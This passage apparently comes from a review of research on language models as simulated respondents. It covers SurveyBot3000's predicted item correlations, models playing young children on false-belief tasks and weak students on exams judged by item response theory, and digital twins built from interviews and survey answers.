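Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the *j*-th numbers in the two lists. This is the formula for Tucker's congruence coefficient, with embeddings in place of loadings. The similarities between all pairs of items form a table like a correlation matrix, so a researcher can run a factor analysis on it without any respondents.

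Yanitski and Westbury compared the wording of the items in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with the answers of 874,434 people. Items closer in meaning tended to have more similar answers, with a correlation of 0.46 across pairs of items. The openness factor derived from the wording closely matched the one derived from people's answers (congruence 0.92), but the best match for agreeableness had a congruence of only 0.52, and most of the extraversion items fell into factors that also contained agreeableness items.

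Items that describe opposite ends of one trait caused the biggest problem. People give opposite answers to such items, but the embeddings barely captured the contradiction. The average similarity between these items was 0.58, compared with 0.57 for items from different traits.

### SurveyBot3000

Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, trained a model to deal with this problem. They started from an existing embedding model that placed "I am the life of the party" about as close to "I keep in the background" (0.35) as to "I make friends easily" (0.32). They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a narrower task) in two steps.

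The first step used about 570,000 sentence pairs, labelled to show which pairs contradict each other. For the contradictory pairs, Hommel and Arslan reversed the sign of the original model's similarity score. The score for "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day", for example, went from 0.46 to −0.46. Training on the new values taught the model to place contradictory sentences in opposite directions.

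In the second step, the model was trained to predict the correlations between people's answers for 74,339 pairs of questionnaire items. This was also meant to stop irrelevant words from affecting its predictions. The original model had rated "I often feel blue" as nearly as similar to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as to "I feel that my life lacks direction", apparently because of the word "often". The finished model, SurveyBot3000, needs only the text of new items, but much of its accuracy comes from the answers that thousands of people had given to other items.

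The cosine similarity of two items now serves as the predicted correlation. Cronbach's alpha follows from the predicted correlations within a scale. To predict how two scales correlate, Hommel and Arslan averaged the embeddings of the items in each scale and compared the two averages. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the human values, after a correction for sampling error in the human data:

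| Prediction | Pilot | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Reliabilities (alpha) | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Correlations between scales | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The pilot used 87,153 item pairs from a data set that the researchers had kept out of training. For the validation, they collected new answers to 246 items on topics including mental health, work and social attitudes, and analyzed the responses of 387 people. The original embedding model reached only 0.33 for item correlations in the validation.

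The researchers preregistered the validation, fixing their predictions and analysis in advance, but they uploaded only the predictions for item correlations. They also relaxed their rule for excluding careless respondents because it would have left only 136 people. The result for item correlations was between 0.57 and 0.59 whichever rule they applied.

The figure for reliabilities needs more caution because it includes 200 scales that Hommel and Arslan made from randomly chosen items. They added these because nearly all published scales have a respectable alpha, which leaves little variation to predict. Telling a random collection of items from a proper scale is much easier than ranking proper scales. For the 57 real scales alone, the correlation was 0.64.

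Predictions for whole scales also look more accurate than they are. The typical error was 0.16 for correlations between scales and 0.17 for correlations between items, so averaging barely reduced it. Scale correlations vary more, so errors of the same size disturb their order less. Hommel and Arslan estimate that a positive prediction for two scales is about as precise as a study with 20 people. If such a study found a correlation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.66. Negative predictions are more precise, comparable to a study with 80 people.

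Accuracy also depended on what the items were about. Without the correction for sampling error, it was 0.75 among items about work but only 0.34 among items about attitudes, partly because attitude items correlate weakly with one another. The model still made errors with opposites, and 19 per cent of the item correlations it predicted to be positive were negative.

These results are good enough for finding existing scales that resemble a new one, or for spotting a scale that is unlikely to be internally consistent. Hommel and Arslan recommend following up every prediction with human data.

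### Predictions by people and by general models

Any reader can get much of the information in the wording. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 254 lay people and 272 academics in psychology and behavioural science to estimate correlations between pairs of items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". Each person saw about 30 of the 249 pairs, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and PersonalityMap estimated all of them. PersonalityMap is a specialised model trained on nearly a million human correlations, none of which involved the items in the test.

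| Predictor | Average error of a single predictor | Correlation of the group's median predictions with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Individually, the models did better than most people. Claude 3 Opus had a smaller average error than about 95 per cent of the academics, and GPT-4o than about 70 per cent. But in the second column the human groups did better than the general models, because taking the median of at least 16 people's guesses cancels out much of their individual error. Three runs of one model are nearly identical, so taking their median removes little error.

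The two columns also measure different things. Suppose three true correlations are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Guesses of −0.9, 0 and 0.9 would correlate perfectly with the truth despite an average error of 0.53, while guesses of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 would have an average error of only 0.13 but reverse the order. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the general models were good at estimating how large such correlations usually are, while groups of people were better at judging which pairs belong together.

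The correlations in the table are not comparable with SurveyBot3000's 0.59, because Schoenegger and colleagues chose the pairs to include many strong relations. A third had correlations below −0.2 and a third above 0.2, which makes them easier to rank. The researchers also tested SurveyBot3000, but it had been trained on the test data, so its good result means little. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus may also have been trained on these data. PersonalityMap had not, but two of the researchers had created it, as they declare in the preprint, *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024).

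### New items from a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook

In *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models* (*iScience*, August 2026), Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy dealt with the problem of familiar items by having GPT-4 write new ones. One of the two questionnaires drew on the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, and included items such as "often suspects others' motives". The other drew on an astrology textbook that assigns traits to the signs of the zodiac.

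Before 600 people answered both questionnaires, GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each item and the relations between items. It made these estimates directly, without playing 600 individuals. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* gives the correlations between the forecasts and the results:

| Forecast | DSM-5 items | Astrology items |
|---|---|---|
| Item averages | 0.71 | 0.85 |
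| Relations between items | 0.74 | 0.69 |

An item's average depends largely on how common or flattering the statement is, so the higher figure for the astrology averages does not make the astrology questionnaire a better measure of personality. Almost everyone would agree with "I like to be treated fairly" and almost no one with "I have robbed a bank". A forecaster could get both averages nearly right, but the items would reveal hardly any differences between people. The correlation also tends to be higher when the true averages are further apart, because small errors then matter less.

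A good measure needs items that distinguish between people and correlate with one another, and the astrology scales did badly on the second requirement. Monsa told Columbia Gorge News that the traits the textbook groups under the fire signs do not go together in real people. If GPT-4 had correctly predicted that the "fire" items would be unrelated, its forecast would have been excellent, but the scale would still have been useless as a measure.

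According to TechRadar, however, people's answers to the astrology items formed broader patterns resembling established personality dimensions, and both questionnaires predicted many life outcomes about as well as a Big Five questionnaire, although the astrology one did worse on mental health. The statements described real differences between people, but grouping them by zodiac sign was wrong. GPT-4 also wrote personality items from a Bosch oven manual, so plausible wording is not evidence that the source text contained any psychology.

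Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the new questionnaires were not on the internet, and nobody had yet answered them, so GPT-4 could not simply have memorised the average answers. But it had probably been trained on many similar statements and published findings about them, and it had worded these items itself. The forecasts therefore show that GPT-4 could generalise to new sentences on familiar subjects, but not how well it would do with items by other writers on a little-studied subject.

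### Comparing language models with a simple text method

If wording carries this much information, a simulated respondent may succeed because of the wording rather than anything it infers about the person. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested this with two surveys, one about self-driving cars (500 people, 22 questions) and one about light electric vehicles (426 people, 21 questions). They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small 20, 50 or 80 per cent of each person's answers and had the models fill in the rest.

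The competing method used only embeddings. It turned every possible answer into a sentence, such as "I strongly agree that self-driving cars would be fun", and picked the answer whose sentence was closest to that of an answer the person had already given. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tried it with two embedding models and measured agreement using a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes near misses less than larger errors.

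On self-driving cars, all three language models beat the text method regardless of the share of answers known. On light electric vehicles, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna beat it when half of the answers were known, but only Gemini did when 80 per cent were known. No language model had a clear advantage when 20 per cent were known, apparently because those four answers provided little useful information beyond similarity of wording.

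The relations between questions followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means the simulated relations have the same shape as the human ones, the language models scored 0.91 to 0.94 for self-driving cars when given 20 per cent of the answers, and the text method scored 0.71 and 0.74. For light electric vehicles, the language models scored 0.87 to 0.91 and the text method 0.91 and 0.95. The language models' one consistent advantage was that, with at least half of the answers known, their completed data sets reproduced the human factor structure, while the factor analysis never reached a solution for the text method.

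Of the two surveys, only the one on self-driving cars is publicly available, so it may have been in the language models' training data. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl also note that many more studies exist on attitudes to self-driving cars. Two surveys are too few to tell whether the models' advantage came from training on these particular answers or from training on more research about the subject.

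## Simulated children and exam takers

Simulating respondents is harder for ability tests than for personality questionnaires, because ability items have right answers and today's language models can solve most exam questions. To stand in for a weak student, a model must get wrong the questions that such a student would get wrong, and get the others right. Ideally, it also makes the same mistakes. For example, a pupil who has not understood fractions may subtract the numerators and denominators separately and conclude that 3/4 − 1/2 is 2/2. If a simulated pupil answers 5/7 instead, a teacher learns nothing from the error about what real pupils misunderstand.

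### Children and false beliefs

Young children are a convenient test case because psychologists know roughly when they begin to pass certain tasks. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. The parent set one of two false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that other people can believe something untrue. In the first, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out playing. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it. In the second, the child discovers that a candy box contains pencils and has to say what a twin sister who has not seen inside will think is in it. Three-year-olds often fail the Maxi task by naming the drawer, and most children pass such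 tasks by about four and a half.

The researchers conveyed the child's age in three ways:

- *Plain*: the prompt introduced a conversation between, for example, a three-year-old and her mother.
- *Explanation first*: the model explained, as an expert on child development, how children come to understand other minds, and then continued the conversation.
- *Transcript*: the prompt contained about 100 turns of a real conversation with a child of the right age, but did not state the age.

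They also varied the temperature and, in the first two kinds of prompt, the sexes of the child and parent. None of these had a consistent effect. There were 12 conversations for each combination of model, age, task and prompt, or 30 with transcripts, so the accuracy at any one age is a rough estimate.

Accuracy generally rose with simulated age. GPT-3.5 followed the expected pattern best with plain prompts and transcripts, but not when it had to explain before answering. For GPT-4, explaining first made the answers more childlike. But in the Maxi task, GPT-4 often answered correctly even when simulating a one-year-old, an age when real children are just starting to say single words. Milička and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy and suspect that training with human feedback contributes to it. They calculated accuracy only from answers that named one of the two expected places or objects,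 so a simulated toddler could score well even if most of its answers were irrelevant.

The simulated children's language also grew more complex with age. The researchers measured the length of the answers and how much a compression program could shrink them, since varied text compresses less than repetitive text. Both measures rose mostly between ages one and two, then levelled off. Real children continue to progress, from two-word combinations at two to short sentences at three and complex ones at four.

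The model sometimes imitated a young child's speech without imitating the child's reasoning. When asked where Maxi would look, one simulated one-year-old said "Cup-cup! Choco!", which is the correct answer in baby talk. In another conversation, a simulated two-year-old said "Cupboard!", and the model added a note that children of this age do not yet understand what Maxi knows. The note was accurate, but a child who did not understand this would have said "drawer".

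The researchers compared the simulated answers with published findings on child development rather than testing real children themselves. They used the transcripts only as prompts, and thought both tasks were probably in the models' training data. Their results show that a stated or implied age can lower a model's performance in roughly the right direction, but not that simulated four-year-olds pass as often as real ones given the same questions.

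### Item response theory

Exams provide much better human data. Test developers try out new items on real people, and *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) reports that the international school survey PISA needs 250 to 750 respondents per item in each country. Researchers hope that simulated exam takers could replace some of this testing. That would work only if their answers showed how difficult each item is and how well it separates more able from less able test takers (its discrimination).

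The percentage of people who pass an item is a simple measure of difficulty, but it depends on who takes the test. Item response theory deals with this by describing people and items separately:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

*P* is the probability that a person answers the item correctly, $\theta$ is the person's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which researchers often set the average person at 0 and the standard deviation of ability at 1. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. For multiple-choice tests, researchers often add a third item parameter for the chance of guessing correctly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, all items have the same discrimination.

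The formula shows why a very able model makes a poor exam taker. With *a* = 1, the chances of passing two items are:

| Test taker | Item with *b* = 0 | Easier item with *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker student, $\theta$ = −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Stronger student, $\theta$ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Language model, $\theta$ = 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The weaker student is 23 percentage points more likely to answer the easier item correctly than the harder one, but the model is only one point more likely, so the items are almost equally difficult for it. A researcher would need about 34 students at $\theta$ = −1 for the difference between the items to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 760 attempts by the model. Even 760 attempts would be enough only if the items people find harder are also harder for the model.

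Simulated students who are all equally able also can't reveal an item's discrimination, however many of them there are. If the discrimination *a* is 2 instead of 1, the weaker student passes the first item with a probability of 0.12 and the stronger one with a probability of 0.88, so the item separates them better. A researcher can only detect this by comparing test takers of different ability.

### Strong models playing weak students

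Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 21 models and four tests: the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. GPT-5 got 92.4 per cent of the SAT mathematics items right without a role and 91.4 per cent as a weak student. Accuracy sometimes rose, as when GPT-4.1 went from 88.8 to 91.5 per cent on SAT reading and writing.

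The researchers deliberately included little detail in the prompts about what a weak student is like, to see how the models would interpret the role. They did not test prompts with examples of real students' errors.

Li and colleagues also treated the models as a class of 21 students and estimated each item's difficulty from their right and wrong answers. Of the medical items in the hardest third for people, 70 per cent were easy for the models, with over 90 per cent of the models solving each one. The rank correlation between the model and human difficulties, which compares only the order of the items, was 0.13 for medicine, 0.31 for Cambridge reading, 0.30 for SAT reading and writing, and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

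A model that nearly always picks the right option may still give it a higher probability on some items than on others. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, therefore used the probabilities that 18 open models assigned to the options. Their items came from the Cambridge tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the official survey of American pupils' knowledge. They adjusted the temperature to bring each model's probabilities as close as possible to the percentages of pupils who chose each option. They did this on the same items they used for the evaluation, so the results are a best case.

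On the easiest level of the Cambridge tests, the probability that the models assigned to the right answer correlated at 0.32 to 0.56 with the percentage of people who answered the item correctly. Most other correlations were weaker. For some fourth-grade history items they were negative, so the models tended to be more confident on questions that children found harder. Model size, which ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, made no clear difference to the correlations, so choosing a small model does not by itself produce a realistic simulation of a weak student.

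### Prompting for proficiency levels

More detailed role descriptions have worked better. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 NAEP mathematics items for grades 4, 8 and 12, with prompts based on NAEP's descriptions of what students can do at four levels. Ten open models each simulated a class of 300 students, with 25 per cent at the lowest level (Below Basic), 35 per cent at Basic, 25 per cent at Proficient and 15 per cent at Advanced.

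For individual models, the share of simulated students who passed an item correlated at 0.40 to 0.78 with the share of real American students who did. Averaging across three of Google's Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the three models for their performance on the same items. Averaging across all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74.

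Acquaye and colleagues concluded that models with weaker mathematics simulate students better. The three Gemma models solved 72 to 83 per cent of the items when they answered without a role. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93 per cent, but its simulated classes reached correlations of only 0.51 to 0.62. But ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B solved 81 per cent, about as many as the strongest Gemma model, yet its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44.

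Small details of the prompt also mattered. When one Gemma model simulated classes of 50 students, giving the students first names associated with different sexes and ethnic groups raised the correlations from 0.57–0.67 to 0.66–0.74. The researchers could not tell whether the names evoked stereotypes or just made the prompts more specific. Random student numbers also raised them, though by less, so stereotypes are unlikely to account for the whole gain.

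### Mixing models of different strength

A researcher can simulate students of different ability by combining models that differ in ability, rather than asking one model to play them all. Liu and colleagues gave 20 college algebra items to six models, 150 times each, and compared the results with those of American undergraduates. On a scale where the students averaged 0, the models' average abilities ranged from −1.81 for Llama 2 to 0.37 for Llama 3. Ability varied much less within each model (standard deviations of 0.29 to 0.58) than among the students (0.98). Researchers found the same narrowing in models' questionnaire answers.

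To build a more varied sample, they took 50 of the students and found the simulated set of answers closest to each student's own. They then drew 100 simulated respondents from the models, in proportion to how often each model had provided the closest match. The table compares the resulting item difficulties with those from the full human sample. The error is the root mean square error, a typical distance between two estimates of *b* that gives extra weight to large differences. For comparison, the items' difficulties ranged from about −2 to 2.

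| Source of the answers | Rank correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | −0.07 | 1.37 |
| Mixture of six models | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| 50 students | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 50 students and 50 simulated respondents | 0.93 | 0.71 |

GPT-3.5 ordered the items almost as well as 50 students did, but its difficulty values were much further off. Llama 2 had the smallest error of the six models, but its order was unrelated to the human one, so both columns are needed to judge a model. The mixture was hardly better than GPT-3.5, although it needed answers from 50 real students to set the proportions. Adding simulated respondents to the students improved the order slightly but made the difficulty values less accurate. The 50 students were also part of the full human sample, which makes the results in every row that includes them look better than they should.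 With only 20 items, the difference between 0.89 and 0.93 is small.

### Conditioning on skill profiles

Students with the same score may lack different skills, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues described each simulated student by a list of skills in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026). They used a 15-item test on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school students had taken. The test requires five skills, such as simplifying fractions and borrowing from a whole number. Since a student either has or lacks each skill, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. In the prompt, they stated in plain words what the student could and could not do.

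The researchers compared three conditions: no profile, profiles drawn at random, and profiles drawn as often as they seemed to occur among the real students. Each cell gives the rank correlation with human item difficulty, followed by the error:

| Model | No profile | Random profiles | Realistic mix of profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66; 3.96 | 0.83; 1.40 | 0.89; 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | 0.24; 6.31 | 0.86; 1.30 | 0.90; 0.90 |
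| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.08; 5.95 | 0.70; 1.07 | 0.75; 1.67 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40; 4.46 | 0.74; 3.38 | 0.73; 3.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54; 4.50 | 0.42; 4.56 | 0.48; 3.78 |

The errors without profiles are large partly because most simulated students passed most items. If nearly everyone passes an item, the formula puts its difficulty far below that of any normal item. Profiles corrected much of this in the Gemini and DeepSeek models with reasoning but helped Qwen 3.5 27B very little. Qwen's simulated students reached only about the ability of an average real student, even when the prompt gave them all five skills.

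The strongest models did best here, whereas weaker models did better in the NAEP study. A likely reason is that a skill profile specifies fairly precisely which items to fail, and following it takes careful reasoning. A general label such as "Below Basic" does not specify where the student's knowledge ends.

Much of the result may also come from the prompt. If harder items require more of the five skills, a model that follows the profiles will rank the items by difficulty in roughly the right order. Trait adjectives create a similar problem in personality studies. The realistic mix relied on answers from the same 536 students the simulation was meant to match, so the random profiles are a fairer test of what a developer could do with a new exam. The method also needs a list of the skills the exam requires, which is easier to write for fractions than for history.

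Profiles made the simulated students more varied, but not as varied as real ones. Without profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five different patterns of right and wrong answers, and 64 per cent of its simulated students had a perfect score. It produced 133 patterns with random profiles and 56 with the realistic mix, compared with 267 among the real students.

Another remedy is to train a model on real students' answers. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which giving a model a numerical ability level, $\theta$, to simulate had almost no effect at first. Training raised the agreement between requested and simulated ability from at most 0.04 to at least 0.73.

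### Ranking items without simulated students

A test developer who only wants to know which items are hard can ask a model to rate their difficulty. This takes much less compute than simulating a class, and the ratings provide a baseline for judging simulations, just as asking a model to estimate response percentages does for surveys.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 items from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with the best of eight prompts for each model, the rank correlations with actual difficulty were only 0.10 to 0.37. Errors ranged from 1.40 to 2.25 points. Giving every item the average difficulty would have produced a smaller error, 1.19, but would not have ranked the items. Most models rated the items as too easy. Adding a constant to the ratings corrects that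 bias but leaves the order unchanged. Mentioning a student's country in the prompt shifted the ratings only slightly and inconsistently.

Accuracy in rank order and accuracy in values can also differ within a subject. In Brant and colleagues' results, mathematics had the largest average error of the four subjects (2.73), but also the highest rank correlation for any single combination of model and prompt (0.45).

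In the study by Li and colleagues, the models' ratings of question difficulty had an average rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.13 in medicine, 0.30 in Cambridge reading, 0.29 in SAT reading and writing, and 0.41 in SAT mathematics. The researchers report that difficulties based on the models' own right and wrong answers matched the human ones even less well. That is true compared with the best models' ratings, but on average the ratings matched about as well as the answers did. Averaging GPT-5's ratings across four prompts (no role and three levels of proficiency) raised its mean correlation over the four tests from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this gain to random errors averaging out, not to successful role-play.

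Medicine is a hard case partly because its exam writers follow strict rules against padding, misleading details and clues in the wording. This leaves few outward signs of difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, got better results by showing models two items at a time and asking which was harder. They turned these comparisons into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model:

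$$P(i \text{ harder than } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j))}$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the difficulties of the two items. The formula has the same form as the one for a student answering an item, with a second item in place of the student.

The researchers used six open models as judges and thirteen as simulated exam takers, and trained a statistical model to combine their output with basic facts about each item. On items held back from training, the best combinations reached rank correlations of 0.45 for the medical licensing exam and 0.49 for the physician assistant exam. Adding the simulated exam takers to the judges' comparisons improved the results only slightly, within the range of chance. A single rating per item from Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the whole procedure, at 0.44 and 0.49.

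In school mathematics, however, simulating students worked clearly better than asking models directly. When Acquaye and colleagues asked their models what percentage of students would pass each NAEP item, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14, far below those of the simulated classes. GPT-4o did no better on the direct question. The simulations' accuracy also depended on the topic. At grade 8, most Gemma models' simulated classes were much more accurate on measurement than on algebra, where correlations were 0.45 to 0.64.

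Comparisons between subjects are only approximate because the studies measured difficulty differently. The SAT items, for example, were labelled only as easy, medium or hard. Still, mathematics has produced the strongest results and medicine some of the weakest. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that reading items suit models better than history items because the passage contains the information, whereas history questions test what pupils remember. Pictures were also more common in the history items, and the models saw only text descriptions of them.

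### Discrimination and typical errors

Two items can be equally hard but differ greatly in discrimination, which is how well they separate strong students from weak ones. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models on the discrimination of 793 Cambridge reading items. They measured discrimination as the correlation between answering an item correctly and a person's total score. This correlation averaged 0.41 on the easiest exam level and 0.24 on the hardest.

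Because of this difference, a model could appear successful just by recognising the exam level, so the researchers also compared items within each level. When they asked the models to estimate discrimination directly, using four prompts per model, the median rank correlation within levels was 0.01 and the highest of the 168 results was 0.17. Giving GPT-5.5 example items with their correct values raised its correlation across all items from 0.13 to 0.26, but lowered it within levels from 0.10 to 0.04. It had apparently learned from the examples what values to expect at each level, but not which items discriminate well.

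Chen and colleagues then treated the 168 combinations of model and prompt as test takers and calculated discrimination from their answers. Within levels, the results had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the human values, which explains about 5 per cent of the variation in the human ranks. The correlation came mainly from real differences between the models. Prompts for low, medium and high proficiency did not reliably simulate students at those levels. The algebra and fraction studies do not test discrimination, because both used the version of item response theory in which every item discriminates equally.

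Simulated students also make different mistakes from real students. Säuberli and colleagues compared their models with a simple rule that gives the right option the same probability on every item and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this rule, and only on the easiest Cambridge level. On one NAEP item, many pupils chose a wrong option that a small Qwen model gave almost no probability. Raising the temperature spreads probability over the wrong options but doesn't show which one pupils find tempting.

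Even the simulated classes that predicted pass rates well had this weakness. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, the most popular wrong answer was the same for simulated and real students on about 31 to 47 per cent of items, depending on the model. An item with four options has three wrong ones, so picking a wrong option at random would match 33 per cent of the time, and the weakest models did no better than that. The researchers describe the results as modestly above chance, but they put chance at 25 per cent for these items.

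## Simulated copies of real individuals

A digital twin is a simulated respondent that represents one real person, whereas most of those discussed so far represented a kind of person or someone a model had invented. Researchers gather a large amount of information about the person, put it into the prompt, and have the model answer new questions as that person would. They then compare each simulated answer with the person's own.

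### Building and scoring a twin

The information usually comes from a long interview or the person's answers to hundreds of earlier survey questions. In most studies the twin is a long prompt, which the software resends with each new batch of questions. The model itself doesn't change.

On a question with a few fixed options, accuracy is the share of people whose twin picks the same option. On rating scales, many teams give partial credit:

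$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|h - t|}{\text{range}}$$

Here *h* is the person's answer and *t* is the twin's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. This measure is generous, since a twin that answers 4 to everything never scores below 0.5 on this scale.

Correlation across people shows whether people who give higher answers to a question have twins that also give higher answers. If all the twins give the same answer, they may still be fairly accurate, but their answers contain no information about how people differ.

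People do not repeat their own answers perfectly, so researchers ask them the same questions again, typically two weeks later. They then divide the simulated copies' accuracy by the people's own consistency.

### Two-hour interviews

The best-known twins come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and improvised follow-up questions. The script covered people's life stories and their views on current issues. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words each, and the whole transcript went into the model's prompt.

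The participants also answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions, and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. They played five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

With GPT-4o, the interview twins matched 69 per cent of the participants' GSS answers, and the participants matched 81 per cent of their own. The ratio of these figures, 0.85, is the source of the widely repeated claim that the twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. The ratio was 0.71 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.70 for twins built from a paragraph that people had written about themselves.

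The study remains a preprint. In late 2026 the team reissued it as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-4o and without 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions. The first column of figures below comes from the new version, and the other two follow from it:

| Source of the answers | GSS answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Progress from the commonest answer to people's own consistency |
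|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin, demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin, survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin, interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Division makes every method look good, because it treats zero as the starting point. Giving everyone the commonest answer, with no language model and no knowledge of the individual, already scores 0.75. The last column starts from that rule instead:

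$$s = \frac{a - b}{c - b}$$

Here *a* is the twin's accuracy, *b* is the accuracy of the most common answer and *c* is people's own consistency. By this measure, the interview closes half of the gap, which is substantial but not the same as 87 per cent. Demographic facts close almost none of the gap.

People's own consistency is not a strict upper limit on a simulation's accuracy. Both of a person's answers contain some chance variation, so a perfect prediction of their settled view could match the first answer more often than their second answer does.

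In 2024 Park and colleagues concluded that interviews work better than surveys, because twins built from survey answers scored only 0.76. The new version found no difference between interviews and surveys, but it used a different model and a different test. The earlier survey twins were given no answers from the same category as the question, whereas the later ones were given every GSS answer except those to the questions being asked.

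Removing a random 80 per cent of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, and replacing the transcript with a list of facts lowered it to 68.7 per cent. Participants stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten during the interview, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. *InterviewSim* (2026) takes the same approach with existing public interviews, which avoids the expense of recording new ones.

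Richer information also made the twins' personality scores more accurate. When the twins had only demographic facts, their Big Five scores were off by an average of 0.65 points on the five-point scale, the same error as giving everyone the sample average. The error fell to 0.57 with the interview, 0.49 with survey answers and 0.47 with both. When people repeated the questionnaire themselves, the error was 0.30.

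Interviews did not make the twins more accurate in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 for every kind of twin. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.66 for the games, but it also found no difference in error between twins with and without interviews.

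Three members of the team, including Park, later founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, and revised the paper afterwards.

### Five hundred answers per person

Outside researchers cannot freely download Park and colleagues' interviews, but anyone can use the data set published in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three sessions, then repeated some of them in a fourth. The questions covered background, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences, and included classic experiments on judgement and decisions about buying products.

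The twins received all the answers except those to the experiments and the buying decisions, which served as the test. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 mini was 71.7 per cent accurate, compared with 81.7 per cent for people answering the questions a second time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 88 per cent, close to Park and colleagues' figure. But random guessing was 59.2 per cent accurate, which would give 72 per cent by the same calculation. Other prompts and models, including one fine-tuned on data from 500 of the participants, had accuracies between 68 and 72 per cent.

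Some of the twins' errors had a clear direction. 98.8 per cent of the twins correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations. About 45 per cent of the people and 4 per cent of the twins refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but protected against a disease with a 10 per cent risk.

### Nineteen new studies

Well-known experiments are a weak test, because a model's training data may include their results. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues therefore invited the same panel back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies covered subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and the sharing of false news. The team preregistered 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share a particular article, and had GPT-4.1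 answer for each participant.

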